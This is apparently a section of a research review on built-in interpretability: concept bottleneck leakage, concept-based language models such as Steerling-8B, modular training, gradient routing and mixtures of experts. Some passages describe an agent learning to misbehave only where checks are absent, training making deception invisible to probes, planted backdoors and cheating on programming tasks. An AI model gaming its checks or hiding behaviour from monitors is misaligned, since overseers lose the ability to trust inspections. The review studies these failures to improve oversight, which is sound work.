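The bottleneck cost nothing on x-rays, and joint training recovered most of what it cost on birds.

Each concept score is itself a trained detector, much like the probes that Wehner and Fritz fitted to toxic replies, except that the model's answer depends on it. The network therefore can't satisfy the detector while computing the answer by another route. But under joint training, the gradient of the task loss also passes through the score and pushes it to encode anything that helps with the answer, whether or not that information fits the score's label. The design therefore falls between training for intrinsic interpretability and training to satisfy detectors, because it imposes a readable form using detectors that training can also distort.

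Koh and colleagues use concept accuracy to estimate how well the scores match the concepts. Accuracy measures how often a score falls on the correct side of the yes/no threshold, but not what other information the score contains.

### How a correct score can carry more than its label

A model might have to distinguish ten equally common bird species, all with black wings, using only the concept "has black wings". It scores that concept with one of ten values from 0.90 to 0.99, so every score correctly indicates black wings. But if each species gets its own value, *f* can identify the species from the second decimal place. The score then carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information, none of which comes from the concept label, because that label is the same for every bird.

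*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage in just these terms, as what the scores reveal about the answer beyond the yes/no labels:

$$I_{\text{leakage}} = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

Here *H* is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the answer, *c* is the label and *ĉ* is the score. In the example, the difference is 3.3 − 0 = 3.3 bits. Identifying one of the 200 species takes 7.6 bits, so three such scores could be enough.

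Joint training can favor a code that stores the species in the exact value of a concept score. With cross-entropy as the concept loss, spreading the scores evenly from 0.90 to 0.99 gives an average loss of 0.057 nats, compared with 0.010 for always reporting 0.99. This adds 0.047 nats to the concept loss, while knowing which of ten equally likely species is present lowers the task loss by ln 10 = 2.3 nats. The code therefore reduces the total loss unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, is above about 49. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 0.01 for birds and 1 for x-rays.

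A larger λ would not rule it out in principle either. If the ten values ran from 0.9990 to 0.9999, λ would have to be above 5,000 to prevent it. Real networks can't place their scores that exactly, so a large λ helps in practice, but it also lowers accuracy.

A strict bottleneck guarantees that the answer depends only on the scores, but the scores may contain information beyond the defined concepts. This guarantee is therefore weaker than the one Gao, Meng and colleagues describe in their survey, which is that the reasoning is grounded in those concepts.

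### What researchers found in the scores

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested these models by making the bottleneck far too small. They trained x-ray models with only one of the ten concepts and compared them with a predictor that received the radiologists' value for that concept.

| | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Average | Error with all ten |
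|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' value | 0.59–0.80 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

A jointly trained model with one concept predicted the grade almost as well as a model with ten, and much better than anyone could from the true value of that concept. The choice of concept hardly mattered. The single number must have held something close to the model's own estimate of the grade, whatever its label.

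Margeloiu and colleagues consider sequential training similar to using the radiologists' values. But sequential training matched or beat those values on all ten concepts, which suggests that its scores held extra information.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training leaks information through the concept scores. Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all the fours and fives from the data, so the correct label for both concepts was always no. Half the remaining digits were odd, so a classifier given only the correct concept labels could reach just 50% accuracy. The second network reached 69% using the first network's concept scores.

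The concept scorer had never been trained on odd and even, so training had not rewarded it for encoding that distinction in its scores. This kind of leakage is a by-product of using graded scores at all, because a score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, and images of different digits lie at different distances. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

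The size of this effect depends on details unrelated to the concepts. In another test, on synthetic data, accuracy was 74.5% with the true concept labels and 95.9% with the scores. Passing the scores through a sigmoid, which keeps them between 0 and 1, reduced the second figure to 89.5%. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy is weak evidence of how relevant its concepts are to the task.

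Joint training made the problem worse when a concept was missing. In one test, the correct answer was yes if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for the signs of only two. Knowing just those two signs allows 75% accuracy, because they determine the answer when they agree and leave a 50% chance of guessing correctly when they don't. (Mahinpei and colleagues put the ceiling at about 83%, but their own network got 75% from the true labels.) The jointly trained model exceeded 90%. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a score containing only information about its own concept would get 0.5.

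Margeloiu and colleagues also tested which parts of a bird photograph affect each score. The score for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and the score for "leg color" didn't depend on the leg. This evidence is weaker because, as they acknowledge, the tools used to map these effects may not suit these models. The labels also partly explain the results. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels, by majority vote, so a model could do well by recognising the species and reporting its usual attributes. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues that researchers need labels for each image before they conclude that the models can't base each score on the relevant part of the image.

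### Remedies and what they cost

The direct remedy is to round every score to yes or no before *f* receives it. In the example with ten species, all ten values become "yes" and no longer carry the 3.3 bits. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on tasks whose concepts were useless by design. Accuracy was still high with graded scores but fell to about 50% with rounded ones, as it should when the concepts are useless.

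Rounding also discards uncertainty. A bone spur scored at 0.51 counts the same as one scored at 0.99, so *f* can't give the first less weight. Nor does rounding stop leakage when there are many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of digit images and labelling each image by the side it fell on. With one such concept, rounded labels predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 56% accuracy. With 100 concepts, rounded labels reached 78% and graded scores reached 92%. Many yes/no labels together can locate an image in that space quite well, even if no single label means anything.

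Independent training, by contrast, never gives *f* a graded score while it learns, so *f* cannot learn a code. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) notes that the answer network tends to do worse as a result, because it learns from perfect labels and then has to work with imperfect scores. In bird classification, independent training was about four percentage points less accurate than joint training.

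Some of the lost accuracy may be recoverable. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed two additions to rounded concepts in 2022. One is a side channel, a set of extra unlabeled yes/no values trained to carry information that the answer needs and the named concepts lack. The other is to predict the concepts one after another, each using the earlier ones, so that the model can take account of which concepts tend to occur together. Predicting them in sequence is slow. The side channel has a more basic problem, because its values are unnamed and a reader of the named concepts therefore sees only part of the reasoning.

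Adding unlabelled units also doesn't guarantee that the named units will encode only their own concepts if the scores are graded. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model with the missing concept a spare unit, the named scores still predicted the third sign with an AUC of 0.68 to 0.69. They count this as a failure, though the AUC fell from 0.75, most of the way to the 0.64 to 0.66 they measured with all three concepts labelled. They also report that the spare unit didn't consistently take on the missing concept, because its AUC varied widely around an average of 0.4. But an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, with the direction reversed, so the unit may have held the missing concept in most runs but in different directions.

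Another approach is to force the scores to be uncorrelated. This fails because uncorrelated numbers can still be closely related. If a number is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, it has no correlation with its own square, though it determines the square. Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each of three concepts from any of the supposedly separate parts of a model trained this way.

A developer can test for leakage by comparing graded concept scores with rounded ones. If the graded scores predict the answer much better, they carry information beyond the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues see this as useful because it shows that the list of concepts is incomplete, and experts can then extend it. Another test is to correct the concepts by hand and see whether the answers improve, which can catch leakage that concept accuracy alone would miss. *Chat-CBM* (2025) reports a dataset on which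 standard concept bottleneck models were very accurate but correcting their concepts did not help, and attributes this to severe leakage.

### Concept bottlenecks in language models

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues built concept bottlenecks into language models, first for text classification. ChatGPT listed concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews and "amazing flavors" for positive ones. Each dataset had between 208 and 476 concepts in total. A second model scored how similar each text was to each concept, and the researchers used these scores as labels to train the concept units. They then trained a linear layer to predict the class from those units.

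Between scoring and training, a step called concept correction sets a concept's label to zero whenever the concept was written for a class other than the text's correct one. For example, if a negative review praises the lobster but complains about the bill, the label for "amazing flavors" becomes zero even though the review praises the food. The corrected label means something closer to "this review praises the food and is positive" than "this review praises the food".

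After this step, any label above zero reveals the correct class. That class isn't available when the model is in use, so the units must learn to predict it. On Yelp reviews, the correction raised accuracy from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above an ordinary model's 97.8%. Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to better concept labels. It is equally plausible that the correction adds the correct class to the labels, which would make the model largely an ordinary classifier and explain why it matches one in accuracy.

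Their evaluation can't easily distinguish between the two accounts. People rated how well each unit's concept fitted the texts that activated it most, giving an average of 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for an earlier method. The reviews that most strongly activate the "amazing flavors" unit would praise the food on either account. Looking only at the strongest activations also misled the SoLU study.

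Removing a concept is a more informative test. Switching off "overpriced" changed the model's prediction from negative to positive on 2,726 test reviews, and another language model judged that 79% of these reviews clearly implied overpricing. So the unit mostly worked as labeled. In the other 564 reviews, it had made the prediction negative without a clear complaint about price. This is consistent with leakage, although the judging model may have missed some complaints.

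### When the concepts aren't enough to write with

No list of concepts is long enough to predict every next word, so Sun and colleagues put an unlabelled layer beside the concept units in their text-generating model. The final layer takes both as input. They trained Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, using only each dataset's classes as concepts, such as world, sport, business and technology for news.

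The final layer could then rely entirely on the unlabelled layer and ignore the concepts. To prevent this, the researchers trained a linear classifier to detect the concept from the unlabelled layer, while training that layer until the classifier did no better than chance. They measured steering by turning up one concept unit and checking how often the model wrote text matching that concept.

| Dataset (number of concepts) | Detection accuracy, without → with this training | Successful steering, without → with |
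|---|---|---|
| SST2 (2) | 96.8% → 96.4% | 57% → 82% |
| Yelp (2) | 98.3% → 98.6% | 69% → 95% |
| AG News (4) | 94.2% → 94.4% | 52% → 85% |
| DBpedia (14) | 99.3% → 99.2% | 21% → 76% |

The DBpedia results are the clearest warning in this work that concept units can detect a topic accurately but have little influence on what the model writes. Without the extra training, the units identified a text's topic 99% of the time, but turning one up produced the right topic only 21% of the time. Sun and colleagues call such results close to random, which is a little harsh, since random text would match one of 14 equally common topics about 7% of the time. Still, the rest of the network clearly made little use of the units.

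The remedy is a penalty like Wehner and Fritz's, but Sun and colleagues keep retraining the classifier and want the layer to lose the information. As with toxicity, a linear classifier's failure doesn't prove that the information is gone.

For instance, suppose one unlabelled unit is 3 or −3, equally often, in texts about sport, and 0 in all others. A linear classifier does best by giving this unit zero weight, since any weight that helps when the unit is 3 hurts when it is −3. The final layer could still use positive values to make the word "football" more likely and negative values to make "goal" more likely, without relying on the named sport unit. The steering results show that the training moved a good deal of influence to the named units, but not how much the unlabelled layer kept. The paper's main text reports no test with a different kind of classifier.

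The generated text also became less natural on some datasets. Generated Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 13.0, measured with the original Llama model, compared with 6.6 for an ordinary model trained on the same data. Sun and colleagues think such differences don't matter, because disfluent text can have a perplexity of about 500.

### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a language model with 8 billion weights, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The company says it is the first language model for which any output token can be traced to concepts people understand, and that it performs about as well as models trained on two to seven times as much data.

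The developers' page on PyPI, a repository of Python software, gives the structure. The model splits its internal representation into three parts:

$$\text{hidden} \approx \text{known} + \text{unknown} + \varepsilon$$

The known part consists of 33,732 concepts that the model learned from labels, and the unknown part consists of 101,196 that it learned without labels. Only a quarter of the concepts therefore had a meaning before training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* interprets the others after training by looking at the words each one promotes, which is also how researchers label the units of a sparse autoencoder. The last term, ε, is a residual that "captures whatever remains".

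That residual is hard to reconcile with Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, which describes a bottleneck that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". A formula with a residual term holds no matter how little the named concepts contribute, because the residual makes up the difference. Steerling-8B is closer to the hybrid designs with a side channel, which Gao, Meng and colleagues describe as giving up some faithfulness for capability.

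The number of concepts also doesn't show how much each prediction depends on them. A model could have 33,732 well-labelled concepts and still draw most of each prediction from the other two parts, as Sun and colleagues' model seems to have done before its extra training. In a few of Guide Labs' examples, changing a concept removed unwanted content from the output, so at least some of the named concepts affect the output.

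Soon after the release, the forum user simulus objected in *simulus shortform* that the design is essentially a sparse autoencoder placed just before the final layer, with a loss that matches its units to labelled concepts. Simulus called this an obvious case of the most forbidden technique and said it could make the model look interpretable while the named concepts have no effect on what it does. The examples from Guide Labs suggest that the concepts have some effect, but a few chosen successes can't show that the effect is large or typical.

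No one seems to have published an independent test of leakage in Steerling-8B. To test for it, someone could remove the unknown part and the residual and measure how much the predictions change. They could also train new classifiers, both linear and nonlinear, to find the known concepts in the parts that aren't supposed to contain them.

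## Networks trained to keep functions in separate parts

Developers can also try to keep a whole ability, such as writing Spanish or knowing biology, in its own part of the network, called a module. A person could then study one module at a time, or delete one and see whether the network loses that ability.

A developer can get modules either by rewarding separation and letting training determine what each module does, or by deciding in advance which data may change which module.

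### A reward for separation

Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, added a score for separation to the loss. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, extended the method to language models. They divide the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix *W* into *k* clusters. The score, called clusterability, is the share of the squared weights that lies inside clusters:

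$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}, \qquad L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda C$$

If all weights were the same size and the clusters were equal, *C* would be 1/*k*. Training raises *C* directly, so a high value confirms only that the training worked.

The researchers tried grouping neurons that had strong connections or similar gradients, but the advantage of doing so disappeared during training. They therefore divided each layer into equal blocks, usually four. In a layer of 64 neurons, for example, the first 16 form one cluster regardless of their function.

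The score is easy to raise. In Pythia-70m with four clusters, it rose from 0.24, about chance, to 0.97 after two passes through the fine-tuning data. But the penalty, unlike weight sparsity, shrinks connections between clusters without removing them, and squaring the weights makes the separation look more complete than it is. With four equal clusters, three-quarters of the weights connect different clusters. If each were a tenth as large as the weights inside clusters, *C* would be 0.97, but they would still make up nearly a quarter of the total weight.

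Golechha and colleagues report no loss of overall performance on the tasks they studied. A one-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 with its clusters completely separate. *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, a 2021 forerunner, found little loss of accuracy in small networks.

To measure circuit size, they pruned a small image classifier separately for each of its ten classes. Circuits in an ordinary network had 61% more weights on average than those in the clustered network, so clustering made circuits about 38% smaller. As with the edge counts for sparse models, some of this reduction is automatic, because most weights between clusters are already close to zero and pruning can delete them with almost no effect on performance.

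Dividing a network's wiring into clusters doesn't guarantee that each cluster does a different job. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) calls separation in the wiring structural modularity and treats functional modularity as a further question. Golechha and colleagues tested what each cluster does by running the classifier with only that cluster switched on, and again with only that cluster switched off. One cluster was sufficient and necessary for recognising deer. However, an ordinary network cut into the same blocks might show similar patterns. In a July 2025 revision, Golechha and colleagues concluded that clustered models have smaller circuits but do not specialise more than ordinary ones.

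Their results for GPT-2 fit that conclusion. In about 30% of the test cases, no single cluster of the ordinary model was enough for the right answer, compared with about 1% in the clustered model. They first took this as a sign of specialisation, but their explanation of how they counted implies that, in many cases, any one of three clusters was enough on its own, which looks more like duplication. It could also mean that attention did most of the computation needed for the answer, since the clusters covered only the MLPs.

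### Choosing which weights each text can change

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, used labels on the data to control where a network learns. The loss stays the same, but the software blocks part of the gradient. In its simplest form, the change to the weights θ<sub>*m*</sub> of module *m* is

$$\Delta\theta_m = -\eta\, a_m(x)\, \nabla_{\theta_m} L(x)$$

where η is the step size and *a<sub>m</sub>*(*x*) is 1 if text *x* may change the module and 0 if it may not.

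Cloud and colleagues block gradients at the activations, which also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) use selective gradient masking, which blocks only the gradients of the weights themselves, as in the formula. They developed it partly through Anthropic's Fellows programme and found that it did less damage to the model's other abilities than blocking gradients at the activations.

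Suppose a model has a small biology block and a large general block. Selective gradient masking treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Blocks that make the prediction | General block changes | Biology block changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Both | No | Yes |
| Labelled as other subjects | General only | Yes | No |
| Unlabelled | Both | Yes | Yes |

During training, the general block predicts some texts alone so that it can work without the biology block. After training, the developer sets the biology block's weights to zero.

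Real classifiers are imperfect, so filtering biology out of the training data leaves some behind, and the model learns from it. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing works better in this case because of an effect they call absorption. Once the biology block predicts biology well, unlabelled biology texts produce little error, so the general block has little to learn from them.

Suppose a model's output on a biology question is *g* + *b*, where *g* comes from the general block and *b* from the biology block, and its loss is ½(1 − *g* − *b*)². The loss has the same slope in *g* and *b*, so training on an unlabelled biology text raises both equally until they add up to 1. If both start at 0, *g* ends at 0.5. If labelled texts have already raised *b* to 0.9, *g* ends at only 0.05, and deleting the biology block removes nearly all of the output. A filtered model has no biology block, so training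 on the biology texts the filter missed would raise *g* to 1.

Real networks are not this simple, but they also show evidence of absorption. Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream, and found that tokens they had not routed, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", also aligned with that dimension. Shilov and colleagues found that Spanish text mainly updated the Spanish block of a bilingual model even when they let all gradients through.

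### Removing a module

The clearest removal result comes from a toy network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuilds the images. Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the numbers and 5–9 to the other, then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It could rebuild images of 5–9 but produced almost the same image for every input showing a 0–4. The decoder is a small neural network, so this is a stricter test than retraining a linear probe.

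Removing an ability was less precise in a language model with 700 million weights. The researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. They deleted those neurons, repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text, and then retrained it on two biology passages to see whether the ability returned.

| Test text | Rise in loss after removal | Rise in loss after repair and retraining |
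|---|---|---|
| Biology with possible uses in weapons | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| General educational web pages | 1.94 | 0.03 |

Deleting the neurons at first hurt performance on general text more than on biology, so they had not been used only for virology. The selective effect appeared after the repair. It extended beyond the 20 routed tokens, since the final rise was still 0.17 without them.

Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The block for biology consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. A model can have a high loss on biology simply because it gives biological terms very low probabilities in every context, so the researchers corrected for each token's overall probability before measuring the loss. Errors rose across many biology tokens.

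They then trained the whole model on a mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything. For comparison, they used two filtered models and a method called RMU, which corrupts a finished model's representations of unwanted material.

| How the researchers removed biology | Steps to relearn it | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
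| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The full training data contained about 137 million biology tokens, so relearning took about two-thirds as many. This suggests that masking removed most of the knowledge, whereas RMU seems to have left much of it in place. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of masking, because the masked model was also somewhat worse at general text and had more to relearn. When the masked model was compared with less-trained filtered models of the same general ability, its advantage over the simple biology filter disappeared in the later stages.

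General knowledge fell by as much as it would have with 5–6% less training compute. On medicine, chemistry and earth science, the masked model did worse than the model trained with only biology filtered out, but better than the one trained without any data on those subjects.

### When labels are missing

To test the effect of mislabelling, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish children's stories, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. They call this ratio leakage, meaning learning in the wrong block rather than hidden information in a concept score.

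With masking, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Filtering always has 100% leakage under the same definition, but it gave a lower loss on English than masking did.

Cloud and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a smaller model trained to forget stories about forests. Their method removed more than filtering did whenever some labels were missing, but it made the model worse at other stories. With complete labels, the model trained with filtering was the most resistant to relearning.

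*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tested a related method with several removable modules on models of up to 5 billion weights. When labels were incomplete, the method removed abilities far better than filtering did, and isolation again improved with scale. A developer could give trusted users a version of such a model with the biology module and everyone else a version without it.

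### Routing instead of punishing

Gradient routing can also help when a developer can check only some of a model's behaviour. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a five-by-five grid. The reward differed between the two only in some episodes. The agent's input showed which squares were subject to checking.

The ordinary approach punished the agent when a check revealed that it had reached a ghost, and rewarded it every other time it reached a target. The agent in effect learned when the detector would miss a ghost, since it avoided ghosts under checking and went to nearby ghosts otherwise.

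For the alternative, the researchers gave the network two modules, one for diamonds and one for ghosts. When a check showed that the agent had reached a diamond, only the diamond module learned from the episode, and likewise for ghosts. Unchecked episodes could update both modules. After training, the researchers used the diamond module alone. With 5% of squares subject to checking, it did about as well as the other methods with six times as much checking.

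Cloud and colleagues conclude that routing avoids Goodhart's law because it influences the network without changing what training rewards. This argument has some merit. In selective gradient masking, no term in the loss rewards the general block for being bad at biology, so poor performance on biology after removal is better evidence than a low score on a probe used as a penalty.

The method is not entirely separate from detector training, however. In the forest experiment, it allowed a *negative* learning rate for the original neurons on labelled tokens. A negative rate trains those neurons to predict the tokens badly, much as a penalty would. Results also depend heavily on choices such as which tokens to route and where. A developer who tunes those choices until removal looks successful needs a different test, such as relearning, to judge the result.

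The grid experiment also had only two behaviours, and each module could produce sensible movements alone. Cloud and colleagues note that this will not be true in general. For example, deleting a module for deception might leave a model that can't do its job.

### What a removal test leaves open

A successful removal shows that an ability depended on a module, but not how the module works. The 64 biology neurons in each layer are ordinary neurons, and nothing in the training discourages superposition among them. A developer who wanted to know how the model reasons about viruses would still need the tools researchers use on any other network.

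The test also doesn't show that the module did only one job. Removing a part that every task relies on would also destroy the model's ability in biology, which is why performance on other text matters. The virology experiment would have looked like a success on the biology loss alone.

Duplication causes the opposite error. If two modules do the same job, deleting either one may change nothing, and the same can happen when researchers ablate single weights. Relearning can expose some of these cases, because an ability that returns after a few examples was probably still partly present. But a slow return doesn't prove that nothing remained, since the speed depends on the examples and the training method.

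The developer also chose the name "biology". In the Wikipedia experiment, it covers whichever articles a classifier put in that category, and the classifier labeled each article as a whole. An article about a chemist may contain a paragraph on enzymes, and an article about an animal may contain a lot of geography. A user could also put the missing facts in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect this to get around their method, as it does filtering.

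These limits are reasonable for a developer who wants to remove a known subject. They matter more when the misbehaviour is unknown, because the developer then has no examples to work from, as in the search for sparse circuits.

### Experts that divide the work

Some networks learn their own division of labour. In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Gao, Meng and colleagues count this as built-in modularity because the routing shows which modules processed an input. People still have to work out what each expert does and label it afterwards.

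Developers usually design the router for performance. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) introduced MoE-X, a model whose router instead favours experts with activations that are easier to interpret. Any claim that its experts specialise therefore needs a held-out measure.

One possible measure is how well a single neuron detects a concept. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) trained probes on single neurons and on larger groups, in both mixture-of-experts and dense language models. A probe on one neuron should do badly if the network spreads the concept over many. In the experts, one neuron was often nearly as good as any larger group, while in dense models it was much worse. The score, F1, falls when a neuron misses examples of the concept or responds to other things. But F1 only covers what is in the test data, so a neuron may have other meanings that nobody tested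 for. The result is also about neurons inside experts, and an expert with many neurons that each detect one concept well may still handle many unrelated subjects.

Removing a whole expert tests its label more directly. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) deleted one expert at a time from image classifiers and recorded which classes lost accuracy. An expert scores perfectly if one class loses all its accuracy and no other class loses any. With 32 experts, some processed unrelated images. One handled alligators, limousines and a quilt, so the label "alligators" would have described only part of its work. Experts became steadily more specialised as their number rose to 1,024.

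The average excludes experts whose removal changed nothing. Some of these may do nothing, while others may have a function that another expert can also perform. A person could still label them from the images that activate them, but the removal test would provide no evidence that the labels were right.

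## What the cases share and where they differ

In each of the eight cases, training had a target, some score improved, and a later test showed what that score had left out.

| Case | What training rewarded or imposed | Does the target refer to good or bad content? | Score that improved | What proved hidden or misdescribed | Test outside training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probes | A low probe score, or replies the probe ranked as less toxic | Yes, toxicity | Toxic replies fell from about 23% to 14% with ranking | Little here, but a penalty in a similar study ruined the original probe without removing the information | New probes fitted after training |
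| Probes on a frozen model | Corrections and retractions that the probes scored highly | Yes, false claims | Unsupported claims fell by 58% for the whole system | True claims that the model gave up when the probes wrongly flagged them | Web checks, though the same checker had labelled the probes' data |
| SoLU | Competition between neurons | No | Neurons that seemed to have one meaning rose from 35% to 60% | Unrelated features in the weak activations | Passages from a neuron's whole range |
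| Sparse layers | Few active units | No | Description score rose from 0.605 to 0.866 | Other routes to the same answer, and vague meanings at low activation | Ablating the neurons in an explanation |
| Sparse weights | Almost all weights zero | No | Circuits became about 16 times smaller | Circuits that disagreed with the full model, in a replication | Predicted errors on unusual lists |
| Concept bottlenecks | Correct scores for named concepts | It names content, usually neither good nor bad | Wrong bird concepts fell from 9.3% to 3.1% | Information about the answer inside the concept scores | Rounding the scores or correcting them by hand |
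| Clustered weights | Large weights inside clusters | No | Clusterability rose from 0.24 to 0.97 | Clusters that specialised no more than an ordinary model's | Running the model with one cluster on or off |
| Gradient routing | Labelled text could change only one module | Yes, subjects to remove | Loss on the subject rose after deleting the module | Other functions in the deleted neurons, and traces of the subject elsewhere | Relearning, and loss on general text |

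The two aims differ most clearly in whether the training target refers to specific content. A toxicity probe measures something the developer wants less of, while a limit on weights applies to every computation. Concept bottlenecks and gradient routing can serve either aim, because people choose the labels, which could be "wing colour" or "deception".

Whether a target concerned content doesn't neatly predict whether something escaped the measure. Something did in all six built-in cases, including the four whose targets had nothing to do with content. The probes on a frozen model, which did target content, did better in their tests than SoLU did.

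### The argument from indifference

Defenders of built-in interpretability can argue that a penalty on a deception probe gives training a reason to make deception undetectable, because it penalizes only the deception the probe detects. They can add that a limit on the number of connections treats those that help a model deceive the same as those that help it close a quoted string, so training has no more reason to hide harmful computation than harmless computation.

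Training against a detector can push the share of flawed models that pass towards 100%, at which point passing is no longer evidence that a model is sound. Limiting a model's weights has the advantage of not pushing that share up, so the share depends on how well people can read the network. The correct predictions about unusual lists also suggest that the limit did more than make sparse models look readable.

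In the built-in cases, however, information ended up hidden even though nothing rewarded hiding it. The digit classifier's concept scores revealed whether a digit was odd or even, although training had not rewarded them for doing so. SoLU's weak activations held unrelated features only because these helped to predict text. Training keeps whatever lowers the loss and can place it where the constraint doesn't apply, while people tend to look where it does. A harmful computation can therefore be missed for the same reason as a harmless one.

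The effect of a limit on weights does not depend on whether a function is harmful, so a harmful function and a harmless one have the same chance of being readable if they are equally common and equally complex. Researchers could therefore estimate how often inspectors would find harmful functions by testing the inspectors on harmless ones. This method fails after training against a detector, because such training affects harmful and harmless functions differently.

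### Rare and complex functions

Equal treatment only helps if harmful functions resemble the ones people have already managed to read, and they may be rarer and more complex.

A fixed number of weights gives every weight a price, namely the loss that it could save if the network used it elsewhere. Call that price μ. Suppose a function comes up on a share *f* of tokens, that having its own unit instead of sharing one would save *b* nats each time, and that the extra unit would take *k* weights. The network does better to give the function its own unit if

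$$f\,b > \mu k$$

Take a price of 0.000001 nats and a unit that needs 40 weights, so the unit must save at least 0.00004 nats per token. A feature for quoted strings that occurs on 1% of tokens and saves 0.1 nats each time is worth 0.001, and it gets a unit. A piece of misbehaviour that occurs once in a million tokens is worth only 0.000002, even if it saves 2 nats, so it has to share units or go unlearned. (The numbers are invented, and real training only roughly approaches the best use of its weights.)

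The formula has no term for harm, but misbehaviour that escapes notice is likely to be rare, which lowers *f*, and deceiving someone probably takes more steps than closing a string, which raises *k*. Gao and colleagues' sparse models are consistent with the second point, since their circuits for harder tasks had more polysemantic nodes.

Measures of readability can have the same bias. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim judge a weight's importance by its average effect on the loss over a body of text, and they treat effects below about 0.000001 nats as noise. A weight that changes the loss by one nat on one token in two million has an average effect of half that threshold, so it would count as noise even if it decided what the model does on that token. They also found that weights with small effects were harder to describe reliably.

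This reply has two limits. A function too rare to get its own unit may also be too rare for the model to learn at all, in which case there is nothing to find. And behaviour that is rare in use may have been common in training. *SafeSeek* (2026) examined backdoors, which are behaviours that someone plants in a model so that only a particular trigger sets them off. In ordinary Llama and Qwen language models, a small part of the network (about 2% of the components in one model and 7% in the other) reproduced the planted behaviour every time the trigger appeared and almost never otherwise. Planting a backdoor usually involves many training examples, so this doesn't show where in a model misbehaviour learned from a handful of cases would be located.

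The argument from indifference shows that a limit on weights does not work like a detector, but it gives no reason to expect that a given flaw will be readable. Misbehaviour that training rewarded often, such as cheating on programming tasks, may well have its own units. This is more doubtful for behaviours that arose as by-products and that the model seldom used during training.

### Soundness and understanding

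A person can misjudge whether a model is sound or how well they understand it, and can make either error without the other. For example, taking SoLU's neurons at face value may lead someone to misunderstand a harmless model. A person who relies on a toxicity probe may trust a toxic model without claiming to understand it.

The main risk of training against a detector is that people will trust the model when they shouldn't. With built-in interpretability, people are more likely to overestimate how well they understand the model. This can also lead to misplaced trust, because they decide how much to rely on an inspection that finds no problems based on how well they think they understand the model.

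Suppose that 10% of models have a flaw, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and that an inspector recognises any flaw in the parts they understand but none elsewhere. The inspector finds nothing wrong in a model and believes they understood 90% of it, but they actually understood 30%.

| | What the inspector believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the model understood | 90% | 30% |
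| Chance that a flawed model passes | 10% | 70% |
| Evidential value of a pass | 10 | 1.4 |
| Chance that this model is flawed | 1.1% | 7.2% |

The inspector is right about every part they read but overestimates how much they read, so they think the model is about six times less likely to be flawed than it is. They also have little reason to run further tests, since they think only a tenth of the model is left to read.

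This mistake is easier to make when labels are neat, as the speech-verb neuron showed. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also examined a neuron whose label, "detects numbers", covers separate weights for numbers of one, two and three digits. An inspector couldn't tell from the label if one of these weights behaved differently from the rest.

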